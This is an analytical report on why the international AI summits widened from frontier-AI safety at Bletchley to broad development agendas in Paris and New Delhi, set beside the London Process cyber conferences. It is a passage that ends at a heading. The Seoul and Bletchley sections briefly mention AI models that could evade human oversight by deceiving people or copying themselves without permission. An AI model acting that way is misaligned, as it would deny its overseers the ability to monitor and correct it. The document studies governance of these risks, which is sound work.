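# Why international technology summits widen their agendas, and what that does to commitments on the most severe risks

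## What does it mean for a summit series to widen its scope?

The AI summits are a series of high-level meetings at which governments, companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with about 100 participants. It focused on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a public introduction to the event, named two dangers: misuse of these models, for instance in a biological or cyber attack, and loss of human control over them. The summit left bias, misinformation and mass automation to other international bodies.

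The fourth summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, had seven working groups, one of them on safety. *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a briefing from the Indian government's Press Information Bureau, lists the groups' subjects as human capital, social inclusion, safe and trusted AI, science, resilience and efficiency, access to AI resources, and economic development.

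Observers disagree about this kind of growth. In *The AI Summit Series*, a policy commentary published before the 2025 Paris summit, Velasco granted that a broad agenda brings attention to issues that other forums neglect, but argued that it also has drawbacks. Leaders who already have the G7, the G20 and the World Economic Forum to attend need a distinct reason to come to another meeting, and they cannot engage deeply with several subjects once there. Indian officials presented the seven groups as the channel through which more than 100 countries had taken part. The disagreement rests on two questions of fact: what makes agendas grow, and whether governments and companies promise less about the most severe risks once agendas have grown.

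### Four fields and four kinds of meeting

Three other fields have a longer history of recurring meetings than AI. Internet governance covers the rules and institutions that keep the internet running, and the related public policy. Cyber norms are shared expectations about how states behave in cyberspace, especially about which targets they should leave alone in peacetime. Biosecurity is the effort to prevent the release of dangerous pathogens. Its central treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975. Each field has its own kind of meeting, and who sets the agenda differs among them.

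The AI meetings are a summit series that different countries host in turn, with no treaty or permanent staff. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a design guide for future organisers, describes the choice of host as ad hoc. The host government invites the participants, picks the themes and leads the drafting of the closing text. In New Delhi, India chaired all seven working groups alongside co-chairs from other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report*.

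UN groups have done most of the work on cyber norms. Each has a mandate, an agreed text that sets out what the group may discuss. Since 2004 the UN General Assembly has set up a succession of these groups by resolution, and each resolution fixes the group's subjects and reporting deadline. Diplomats in a group can argue over emphasis, but they need the other states' consent to add a subject, and no host country can add one on its own.

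The countries that have joined the Biological Weapons Convention meet in Geneva roughly every five years to review it. The treaty's articles form a fixed part of the agenda, and a preparatory committee of the same countries decides the rest.

The Internet Governance Forum is an open forum that does not negotiate agreements. It came out of a UN summit in Tunis in 2005 and has met every year since 2006. A UN paper on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, describes it as a "neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process" with no part in running the internet. The UN Secretary-General convenes it, and an advisory group drawn from governments, business, civil society and the technical community builds the programme, largely from proposals that anyone can submit. The founding text, which the advocacy group IP Justice reproduces in *The Mandate of the IGF*, allows the forum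 to take up issues that "do not fall within the scope of any existing body", which puts few limits on its agenda. The General Assembly made the forum permanent in 2025, according to BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's Paragraph 72 and the Forum That Could Not Decide*.

### Scope, and three ways it grows

Political scientists treat scope as a basic feature of any international arrangement. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) define it with the question "What issues are covered?" They distinguish it from four other features: who belongs, how far members centralise tasks, who controls decisions, and how easily the rules adapt. The distinction is useful because a summit's agenda and its membership can grow independently. A 1965 trade deal between the United States and Canada that dealt only with cars is at the narrow end of their scale. The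 Antarctic treaty system, which covers scientific, economic and political questions, is at the broad end.

The scope of a meeting or series is the range of issues it takes up, as its agenda, working groups and final text show. A series widens its scope when that range grows from one meeting to the next, which happens in three ways.

- **Adding topics.** At the Seoul summit of May 2024, leaders placed innovation and inclusivity beside safety, as the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records.
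- **Shifting attention between topics.** In Paris in February 2025 safety stayed on the agenda, but as one part of one workstream out of five, by Velasco's account.
- **Redefining the central topic more broadly.** At the Tunis talks, governments stretched internet governance from domain names and numbers to public policy at large.

A summit series can widen its scope a little or a lot. Velasco and colleagues distinguish a summit on advanced AI that also covers the benefits of the same systems, as Seoul did, from one that covers topics not specific to those systems, such as misinformation in general or the future of work. In the narrower case, the governments and developers who came for the original subject are still the right participants. In the broader case, the organisers need to involve many more technology companies and risk bringing in older disputes, such as how to govern social media.

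Redefinition is the hardest form to spot because the heading on the agenda may hardly change. In Tunis the change was explicit. Governments noted in the *Tunis Agenda*, published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, that the internet had grown from "a research and academic facility into a global facility available to the public". APC, a network of civil society groups that reported from the talks, described the outcome as a forum for broad public policy issues and a separate process of cooperation on the narrow questions of names and numbers. The change in New Delhi was less explicit. The working group was on "Safe and Trusted AI", but the matching section of the declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), is titled "Secure and Trusted AI" and covers the security of AI systems, voluntary measures by industry and policies that leave room for innovation.

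### Measuring scope

Issues have no natural unit. Koremenos and colleagues concede that there is no general answer to whether trade in all commodities is one issue, or whether farm goods and manufactures are two. They advise watching a single arrangement over time and looking for matters that negotiators could clearly have handled separately, or had never joined before. Comparing summits within a series is therefore safer than comparing across fields. Even within a series, there are four ways to measure scope, and each can mislead.

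Counting agenda items is the simplest way to measure a summit's scope, but it is a rough one. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit Day 1 and 2 Programme* lists separate roundtables at Bletchley on misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability and loss of control, but all three concern the dangers of frontier models. A programme can also omit topics that people discuss. The UK government's chair's statement after the summit reported "substantive discussion" of AI's effects on society. A narrow agenda can also produce weak commitments. Velasco and colleagues credit the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, partly to its clearly defined scope. The Mediterranean Plan against marine pollution also had a narrow subject, but its members reached consensus by dropping every meaningful restriction on dumping, according to earlier research cited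 by Bernauer et al.

The number of working groups depends on how the host divides the work. Three of New Delhi's seven groups, on human capital, social inclusion, and economic development and social good, overlap so much that another host might have combined them. A group's name also only loosely indicates what it covers. Under "safe and trusted AI", the Press Information Bureau listed both India's planned AI safety institute and a scheme to bring affordable AI to informal workers.

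A third approach is to measure how much of the final text each topic takes up. By this measure even Bletchley looks broad. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) has ten main paragraphs and does not mention frontier AI until the fourth. The earlier paragraphs mention housing, jobs, health, food security, biodiversity, privacy and bias. Diplomatic texts tend to open with the concerns of everyone who must sign, so the space given to a topic reflects courtesy as well as priority.

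The Seoul ministers' statement shows a different flaw in judging a text by proportions. Safety fills only six of the thirteen numbered paragraphs in its thematic sections, but two of those six describe severe risks more exactly than anything in the Bletchley text. One covers models that could meaningfully help non-state actors develop or use chemical or biological weapons. The other covers models that could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. Proportions alone would suggest that the ministers had moved away from the subject.

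Software can do the counting when there is enough text. *What Drives the International Development Agenda?* (2017) used language processing on governments' speeches in the UN General Debate from 1970 to 2016 to identify the main development topics and the factors that lead governments to emphasize them. The four AI summits have produced only a handful of short documents, far too few for such statistics to mean much. Giving a speech also commits a government to little, so the method tracks attention but doesn't show what anyone agreed to do.

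The list of participants is a proxy for a summit's scope, on the theory that more kinds of people bring more kinds of subject. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, put attendance at 100 for Bletchley, over 1,000 for Paris and 600,000 for New Delhi. New Delhi was the first summit in the series that did not require an invitation, so its figure is hardly comparable with the other two. Alanoca and Okolo add that civil society groups had no place in the main discussions on the day the heads of the large technology companies appeared. Sources also disagree on smaller counts. Carnegie gives 27 countries for 2023, while the Bletchley Declaration lists 28 and the European Union.

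### Participation, depth and the forms of a commitment

Participation is the number of countries, companies and other groups that take part or sign, and the number taking part can differ from the number signing at a single event. In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union signed the ministers' statement the next day.

Depth is harder to define. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, measure a treaty's depth by how much it changes states' behaviour from what they would have done without it. They were answering scholars who took high rates of treaty compliance as a sign that international cooperation works well with little enforcement. In their analogy, a school district cuts rehearsals by 75 percent and its orchestra still makes few mistakes. The school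 board might conclude that rehearsals are useless, when in fact the players have switched to easier music. Governments also choose which treaties to join, so high compliance may show only that those treaties required little change.

The same test works for promises outside treaties, whoever makes them. A company that pledges to publish a safety policy it has already published has made a promise of no depth, however grave the risk the policy covers. The test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what a signatory would otherwise have done. Downs and colleagues suggest two substitutes, the situation at the time of signing or a projection of the earlier trend, and admit that both are crude. They are even cruder for AI, because company practice was already changing quickly.

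Depth also doesn't depend on how clear or alarming the language is. The Seoul ministers described severe risks precisely, but they agreed only to work on identifying the thresholds at which risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit.

Most promises in these fields are either declarations or voluntary commitments, neither of which is legally binding. A declaration is a political text that governments endorse at the end of a meeting. The New Delhi declaration is an extreme example of non-binding language. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and in six places the endorsers merely "take note" of an initiative. A voluntary commitment is a specific promise by a government or a company that no law enforces. In Seoul, for example, leading AI companies promised to present frameworks for managing risk by the Paris summit. Declarations tend to attract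 more endorsers, but voluntary commitments are easier to check, since someone can ask later whether the company did what it promised.

Under the consensus rule, states adopt a text only if none of them objects. The UN cyber groups and the reviews of the Biological Weapons Convention follow this rule, so one government can block what all the others want. At the AI summits, a country that dislikes a declaration can decline to sign it, as the United States and Britain did in Paris, and the others can still publish it. Many scholars also expect a trade-off between how many states join an agreement and how much it requires. They reason that reluctant members sign only what demands little of them, an argument Gilligan (2004) sets out.

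### What counts as a severe risk

Severe risks are the gravest harms a field faces. In AI, the countries at Bletchley acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and the Seoul ministers specified two cases, weapons and loss of oversight.

In biosecurity, the severe risk is biological weapons made by a state or a terrorist group. In cyber norms, it is a state's attack on critical infrastructure such as power grids, water supplies or hospitals. Both fields overlap with AI, since biological and cyber attacks were among the misuses that worried the British organisers in 2023, and the Seoul ministers cited the Biological Weapons Convention.

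Internet governance has no close equivalent to a catastrophic risk. The nearest is the break-up of the global network into national or regional ones that no longer connect reliably. That would do great economic and political damage, but probably gradually, through many separate laws and technical choices, and without mass casualties. The field's long record is therefore better evidence of why agendas grow than of how that growth affects commitments on catastrophic risks.

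## How did the AI summits move from safety to a general agenda?

Each of the four AI summits ended with a text that governments signed or endorsed. The word "risk" occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 and not once in the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026. After Bletchley, South Korea added topics, France shifted attention away from safety, and India redefined safety as security.

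### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government called its meeting of 1 and 2 November 2023 the AI Safety Summit. The government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) puts attendance at about 150 representatives over the two days, while other accounts give a round figure of 100. The organisers had published five objectives that September. Four dealt with the risks of frontier AI and with what governments, companies and researchers should do about them. The fifth was to show how safe development would allow people to use AI for good.

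The programme that the UK government released about two weeks beforehand gave most of the first day to eight roundtables, four on risks and four on what developers, national policymakers, the international community and scientists should do. The risk roundtables covered misuse, sudden leaps in capability, loss of control, and the effects of frontier AI on society: disrupted elections, bias, crime and global inequality. The organisers had meant to leave bias to other bodies, but the programme included it, though only as an effect of the most capable models.

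Participants widened the discussion further. Many argued that governments should tackle existing harms, such as biased systems and false narratives around elections, as urgently as the risks from frontier AI. They also discussed skills, access to data and computing power, and the position of developing countries. Britain, Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and other partners announced an £80 million programme on AI for development in Africa. Most of the subjects that India made pillars of its 2026 summit had therefore already come up in 2023, though only as minor topics.

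Some of the ideas about severe risks went well beyond what governments signed. Several participants said that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. Others suggested that governments should presume models dangerous until developers prove them safe, or should test models early in training. Participants agreed to return to these ideas in South Korea and France, but neither the Seoul texts nor the Paris statement contains a legal requirement, a presumption of danger or a plan for testing during training.

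The United States and China were among the countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024, according to the UK government. The signatories looked ahead to "future international AI Safety Summits", but no later host used that name.

### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. *The AI Seoul Summit*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, attributes the event's lower attendance and lighter news coverage compared with Bletchley to its billing as a "mini summit". Leaders met by video on the first day, and digital ministers met in person on the second. President Yoon Suk Yeol opened the summit by saying it would "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity".

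The leaders declared that safety, innovation and inclusivity were "interrelated goals". Their nine-paragraph declaration contained nothing about catastrophic harm or loss of control. They referred to frontier AI in only one paragraph, where they noted the safety commitments that companies had made at the same summit.

The text that ministers agreed the next day still included the severe risks, in a safety section that came before sections on innovation and inclusivity. Those two sections covered small firms' access to AI resources, low-power chips, digital literacy and the UN's development goals.

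China signed at Bletchley but is not among the ministers listed in the copy that the Australian government published. Brazil and Ireland are also missing, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. According to CSIS, the organisers invited China only to the ministers' meeting, as Britain had done at Bletchley. One of the leading AI powers has therefore not endorsed the most exact wording on severe risks in the series.

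Practical work on safety continued as the summits added topics. By the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced plans for AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, like those in Britain and the United States. In Seoul the leaders signed a statement of intent that such institutes would cooperate as a network. CSIS counted this as one of the summit's two substantive results.

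### Paris, February 2025

France named its summit of 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit and co-chaired it with India. Participants came from more than 100 countries. French officials had told CSIS in 2024 that safety would be only one of five topics, and the summit gave it less attention than that plan implied.

The preparatory group on AI governance, for example, set out to map the whole field through "a broad lens", from technical standards to ethics guidelines, and included safety frameworks as one item. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, by the group's Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, reports that 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups met for seven months.

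The closing text is the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full. The signatories listed six priorities:

- access to AI, to narrow digital divides
- open, ethical, safe and trustworthy AI
- innovation without market concentration
- the future of work
- sustainability
- international cooperation

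They announced a platform for AI projects in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories on jobs. None of the three addresses severe risks.

Fifty-eight countries signed, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that the United States and Britain refused. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives a later count of 61 countries, still without those two. Six of the 28 countries that had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration are missing from the Canadian list: the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye.

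Britain and the United States refused to sign for different reasons. A British government spokesperson said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. The United States wanted less governance. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that his speech was about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The refusals are therefore poor evidence that the wide agenda in Paris put governments off, though the British complaint was partly about what the wide text left out.

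### New Delhi, February 2026

India called its summit the AI Impact Summit and organised it around three "Sutras" (People, Planet and Progress) and seven "Chakras", or pillars, that the working groups had prepared. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), a newspaper report that gives 81 endorsers in its headline but 88 in its text. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* reports that companies also made voluntary commitments, including one on testing AI systems in under-represented languages.

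The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) shows that EU member states received a revised draft of the declaration on 10 February. The final text is dated 19 February, but Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that India released it only late on Saturday 21 February, a day after the summit ended and a day later than most people expected.

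Counts of the endorsers differ because countries kept joining. On 21 February there were 88, which the Indian IT minister broke down into 86 countries and two international organisations, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). The two organisations are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. By 24 February Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The total is 92 in some later counts. At least thirty or so of the countries that took part had not endorsed the text when India announced it.

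The United States endorsed this declaration a year after refusing to endorse the Paris one. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who led the American delegation, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The wording made it easy to hold both positions, because endorsers promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty" and nearly all the initiatives in the text are voluntary. China, Britain and Iran also endorsed the declaration.

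### The texts side by side

The governments at Bletchley first addressed severe risks in the fourth paragraph of their declaration. They divided these into deliberate misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also warned of "catastrophic" harm, a word that appears in none of the later texts. In the seventh paragraph they returned to loss of control and encouraged developers to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The governments' own tasks were to understand the risks and build policies suited to each country.

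The ministers' statement in Seoul included details about severe risks that are not in the leaders' declaration. The ministers replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" and were much more specific about weapons and loss of oversight. They also acknowledged "the necessity of preventing the misuse or misalignment" of highly autonomous systems, and planned to define the capabilities that would count as severe.

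The Paris text has a paragraph on trust and safety, the fifth of six. In it, the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity", the only risk they named. The text covers severe risks only by referring to the earlier summits, so someone who had not read the texts from those summits would not learn what the danger was.

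The New Delhi Declaration does not contain the words "safety", "harm" or "frontier". *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026) reproduces the full text, which has two paragraphs on "Secure and Trusted AI", the third of seven pillars. In the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, governments called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them "especially urgent". In the 2026 section on secure and trusted AI, they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". The newer wording replaces "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important", and it omits the reference to ways of addressing the risks.

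The table shows the number of themes and the number of paragraphs about severe risks. The themes are the headings or priorities that the signatories chose. Bletchley has one theme because its only declared agenda is "for addressing frontier AI risk". A paragraph counts as about severe risks if it names catastrophic or severe harm, weapons capable of mass casualties, or loss of human control over AI. General words such as "safe" and "trustworthy" do not qualify, and neither does a reference to an earlier summit. The count treats bullet points as part of the paragraph that introduces them and excludes the annex to the Seoul leaders' declaration.

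| Text | Themes | Paragraphs on severe risks | Paragraphs that mention frontier AI | Uses of "risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 1 | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 18 |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 3 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 4 |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 3 | 4 of 19 | 7 of 19 | 22 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | 7 | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 0 |

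The numbers are small, and a different counting rule would change some of them. Counting every paragraph that mentions frontier AI triples the Bletchley figure, but Paris and New Delhi score zero under either rule, so no reasonable rule would change the pattern. The two later texts are somewhat shorter than Bletchley's, but not by enough to explain why uses of "risk" fell from 18 to one and then to none.

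Attention to severe risks did not fall steadily as the summits added themes. The number of themes rose from one at Bletchley to three at Seoul, yet the ministers at Seoul wrote more about severe risks than the governments at Bletchley had. The passages on severe risks disappeared in Paris, when the number of themes doubled to six. New Delhi added only one more theme, and the strict count of such passages was already zero. The increase at Seoul suggests that a longer agenda does not automatically crowd out severe risks.

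The United States signed at Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, while China signed at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. The text they both endorsed at New Delhi in 2026 does not name severe risks, so the Bletchley Declaration is the only one in the series that does and has the support of both countries.

### Three options for scope

*The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a guide for organisers that Velasco and colleagues published just before the Paris summit, offers three options for the scope of the series. These help to classify each meeting, although the guide assumes that the governance of advanced AI must remain the central focus under all three.

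The narrowest option covers only the governance of advanced AI, mainly its safety. Velasco and colleagues took Bletchley as the model. They thought this scope allowed concentrated progress on the most serious risks, but could make a summit seem too focused on the negative side of the technology. Bletchley fits the description fairly well, although its fourth risk roundtable and much of its discussion covered broader topics.

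A middle option adds the opportunities that the same advanced systems offer, such as faster scientific discovery and fairer access to the benefits. Seoul was the precedent, but it matches this option less closely than Velasco and colleagues suggested, because the ministers' passages on digital literacy, small businesses and copyright apply to AI in general, including much simpler systems.

The widest option adds subjects that have no particular link to advanced AI. Velasco and colleagues cited the French plans as an example, because the tracks included "the future of work" and "innovation and culture". They questioned whether all of these topics needed coordination at summit level.

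The memo predates the New Delhi summit. India's agenda resembles the memo's widest option, since its pillars include vocational training, energy efficiency and social empowerment. But that option combines advanced AI governance with other topics, and the New Delhi Declaration covers only the other topics. The summit as a whole fits the option better than the declaration does, because a working group on safe and trusted AI met beforehand. The Paris statement is a borderline case, because its only link to the original subject is its references to the earlier summits.

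### Dilution or a fuller agenda

In 2024, before the Paris summit, CSIS reported critics' complaint that extra topics had diluted what made the British summit distinctive among the many diplomatic initiatives on AI, and judged that the complaint "has some merit". The Paris statement supports the point about overlap with other initiatives. Its signatories acknowledged existing work on AI by the UN General Assembly, UNESCO, the African Union, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the European Union, the G7 and the G20. Nearly all of the priorities they listed were already being addressed by at least one of those bodies. Fortune wrote that the week in New Delhi was "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments", but the earlier summits, including Bletchley, produced no binding commitments either.

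The organisers of the later summits have defended their agendas as more comprehensive and said that the conversation had moved on since Bletchley. In their declaration, the leaders at Seoul called it important to discuss safety, innovation and inclusivity together. The signatories in Paris treated safety as a subject on which the earlier summits had already made progress. India presented its declaration as evidence of what the state broadcaster's report, *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026), calls "a broad-based global consensus" on AI for growth and social good.

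The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, made a case for a wide scope that does not depend on any host's interests. It warned that a definition built mainly on extreme risks would in practice leave every existing AI system outside international governance. Biased decisions by current systems already harm people, whereas the institute regarded the extreme risks as speculative. This is a strong reason to govern ordinary AI somewhere. It is a weaker reason for the AI summits to do it, because other bodies were already working on those harms while, as Velasco and colleagues pointed out, no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems.

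The texts support part of each reading. The organisers are right that a broader agenda can leave room for severe risks, as it did at the ministers' meeting in Seoul. But "moving on" is a poor description of what followed, because the Seoul ministers had set themselves further work on thresholds, with proposals due before Paris, and the Paris signatories neither reported a result nor renewed the task.

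### Plans for Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two strategic priorities: AI as a driver of "prosperity and progress for all", and AI's "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Officials describe the framework as open enough to adapt to developments in the field.

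On paper, the Geneva agenda is closer to Seoul's than to New Delhi's, with two priorities instead of seven pillars, and the word "safe" returns in one of them. But the announcements do not mention frontier models, weapons or loss of control, and "safe use" could mean only that people use AI sensibly. More could still be added during the preparations. The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, to help shape the summit's content, and it plans preliminary events and consultations called "Road to Geneva". The main event is expected to cost about 6 million Swiss francs, and sponsors will have no influence over the official agenda, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

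Swiss ministers have given some hints about what their summit will emphasize. In July 2026 Albert Rösti, whose department leads the preparations, spoke in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting that the signatories in Paris had promised to help start. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that he said Switzerland would press for the participation of developing countries and for closer links between rule-making, science and practical uses. The threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026).

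## How much of the agenda does the host country decide?

The Swiss government chose the priorities for the 2027 AI summit itself, as hosts in the series do. A host also pays much of the cost and wants a success to show at home, so it has reason to use its control over themes, invitations and drafting for its own ends.

The four AI summits took place within about 27 months, which makes it hard to separate the host's influence from other causes. The Global Conference on Cyberspace, also called the London Process, has a longer record, with five hosts between 2011 and 2017. Like the AI summits, it began when Britain invited governments, companies and civil society to discuss the dangers of a fast-spreading technology, then moved from one host government to the next.

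### What a chair can do

Research on this kind of influence deals mostly with the chairs of negotiations. Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, asks why governments, which guard their authority closely, routinely let one participant control the procedure. He argues that talks among many governments tend to fail without a chair. The agenda may fill up with too many proposals for serious bargaining on any of them. Governments may miss a deal that all of them would accept, because each hides how far it is willing to go. The group also needs someone to speak for it to outsiders. Governments therefore ask the chair to manage the agenda, broker agreement and represent the group.

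Each of these jobs gives the chair power. A chair who manages the agenda decides the order and format of the sessions, who speaks, and how to sum up the results. A chair who brokers agreement meets governments one at a time, learns in confidence what each would accept, and then often writes a single draft to replace the competing proposals. A chair who represents the group can make deals with outsiders that the other members cannot fully observe. Tallberg assumes that chairs will use these advantages both for the common good and for their own benefit.

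Suppose governments would prefer any of four draft texts to no agreement. Without a chair, they might find none of the four. A chair who knows what each government will accept can find them all, then steer the meeting towards the one the chair's own government likes best. The other governments still prefer that text to no agreement, so they have little reason to object. If only one text is acceptable to everyone, the chair can help governments find it but cannot use the choice of text to favour its own government.

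The chair's freedom therefore depends heavily on the decision rule. It is smallest when every government must agree, because the range of acceptable texts is then narrowest, and larger under majority voting. The way governments choose the chair also matters. When the job rotates, they tolerate some favouritism from the chair because their own turn will come, and short terms limit the harm any one chair can do. Tallberg expects the main drawback of rotation to be discontinuity between chairs. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who also studied chairs in multilateral talks, concluded that a chair's influence depends on political support for its initiatives, the scope of its mandate and the decision rules.

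Tallberg's article is purely theoretical; he tested the argument in a separate book, mainly on European Union negotiations. A summit host differs from the chairs he describes, mostly in ways that give it more power. It chooses the participants, which a chair rarely does. It can also close the meeting with a chair's statement, which sums up the discussion in the host's own words and needs nobody's signature. Tallberg's chairs have to keep agendas short enough for governments to reach a bargain. A summit can end respectably without a bargain, so its host has less reason to leave topics out.

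Tallberg also sets out a rival theory, in which chairs stay neutral because they are widely expected to. If that theory applied to summits, hosts would avoid using the meeting to promote themselves.

### Britain's broad beginning

In February 2011 William Hague, then Britain's foreign secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that Britain was prepared to host a meeting on "norms of acceptable behaviour in cyber-space". His speech, *Security and freedom in the cyber age*, described an email that a hostile state's intelligence agency had sent to three of his staff, with malicious code in the attachment. But only one of the seven principles he proposed mentioned the conduct of governments. The others covered access, tolerance, openness to new ideas, privacy and intellectual property, crime, and fair competition. By July his aim was broader, and in the UK government's *Foreign Secretary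 to host International Cyber Conference* (2011) he hoped for a consensus on how to realise the internet's "enormous economic and social benefits".

About 700 people from 60 countries came to London for the conference in November 2011. The UK government's *London Conference on Cyberspace* (2011), which contains Hague's closing statement as chair, lists five themes, of which only international security dealt with how states should treat each other online. On that theme, delegates agreed that the immediate next steps should go through a UN expert group and regional organisations, and they had "no appetite" for legally binding instruments. The series therefore had a wide agenda from its first meeting and relied on other bodies for progress on its founding subject.

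Two accounts attribute some of this to rivalry with Russia and China, which had submitted a code of conduct to the UN two months before the conference. Hurwitz (2013), in *A Scene from the Road to Cyber Governance*, wrote that London concentrated on internet freedom in response to the code, because it would have given states more control over the internet within their borders. *Destination India for Global Conference on Cyberspace 2017*, a brief from the Indian defence think tank IDSA, describes the whole conference as a response to Russian and Chinese efforts. The code itself can explain only the emphasis of the November conference, since Hague had offered to host the meeting seven months before the code appeared.

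| Conference | Themes the host declared | Closing text |
|---|---|---|
| London, November 2011 | Economic growth and development; social benefits; safe and reliable access; international security; cyber crime | Chair's statement |
| Budapest, October 2012 | London's five | Chair's summary |
| Seoul, October 2013 | Economic growth and development; social and cultural benefits; cyber security; international security; cyber crime; capacity building | Framework that participants agreed, attached to a chair's summary |
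| The Hague, April 2015 | Freedom; growth; security | Chair's statement |
| New Delhi, November 2017 | Growth; digital inclusion; security; diplomacy | Chair's statement, after a planned declaration failed |

The number of themes rose from five to six, fell to three, then rose to four, which suggests that hosts had no steady tendency to add topics. Hosts had more influence over what each meeting emphasized, who was invited and which project it launched.

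### Budapest and Seoul

The UK government's *Budapest Conference on Cyberspace* shows that Hungary kept London's five themes. Hungary used its discretion mainly to choose the speakers. In CircleID's *The London Process Arrived in Budapest* (2012), the internet governance scholar Wolfgang Kleinwächter complained that the organisers admitted people by invitation only and gave no workshop speaking slots to Human Rights Watch, Freedom House or similar groups. He thought such speakers would probably have challenged Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, who presented Hungary to the conference as a "Country of Freedom". Kleinwächter also noted that other bodies were already dealing with every issue discussed in Budapest, an objection critics later made to the AI summits.

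Hungary hosted the Budapest conference but could not control what its guests said. According to IDSA, the Chinese representative asked whether he was at a conference on human rights or cyber security. Hurwitz thought Budapest was closer to Britain's original idea than London had been. He also recorded discussions on capacity building, meaning training, funding and technical help for countries with fewer resources. Britain was still shaping the series, though it was no longer the host. Hague announced a British centre for capacity building, with £2 million a year, in *Foreign Secretary speech at the Budapest Conference on Cyberspace*.

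South Korea made capacity building a separate theme, which the UK government's *Seoul speech by British Foreign Secretary on cyberspace* describes as "new for this Conference". Korea was only partly responsible for the addition, given the talks in Budapest and the British funding. IDSA suggests that it also came from a UN expert group, which had recommended capacity building earlier in 2013.

Korean officials used another power that Tallberg describes, the single draft. They wrote a text before the conference for participants to discuss. Arms Control Today's *Conference Produces Cyber Framework* (2013) reported that delegates from 87 countries accepted the resulting text, which gave the UN a leading role and acknowledged a recent finding by UN experts that existing international law applies in cyberspace. It was the only text in the series that participants, and not just the host, endorsed.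 Its main statement on state behaviour repeated what the UN experts had already settled, as Tallberg's account predicts when a chair needs everyone's consent.

The hosts also used the conference to advance national business interests. *Seoul Conference on Cyberspace 2013* (2013), a South Korean Foreign Ministry newsletter for foreign readers, reports that the president and the foreign minister both promoted the "creative economy", the government's economic slogan at the time. In meetings on the sidelines, the foreign minister "actively pursued sales diplomacy" for Korean companies. He asked Sri Lanka for help with refinery and power station projects, and signed an agreement with Hungary to prepare for Korean firms to enter its nuclear power market. These dealings took little away from the cyber agenda, but they help explain why a government would volunteer to host a conference of 1,600 people.

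### The Hague

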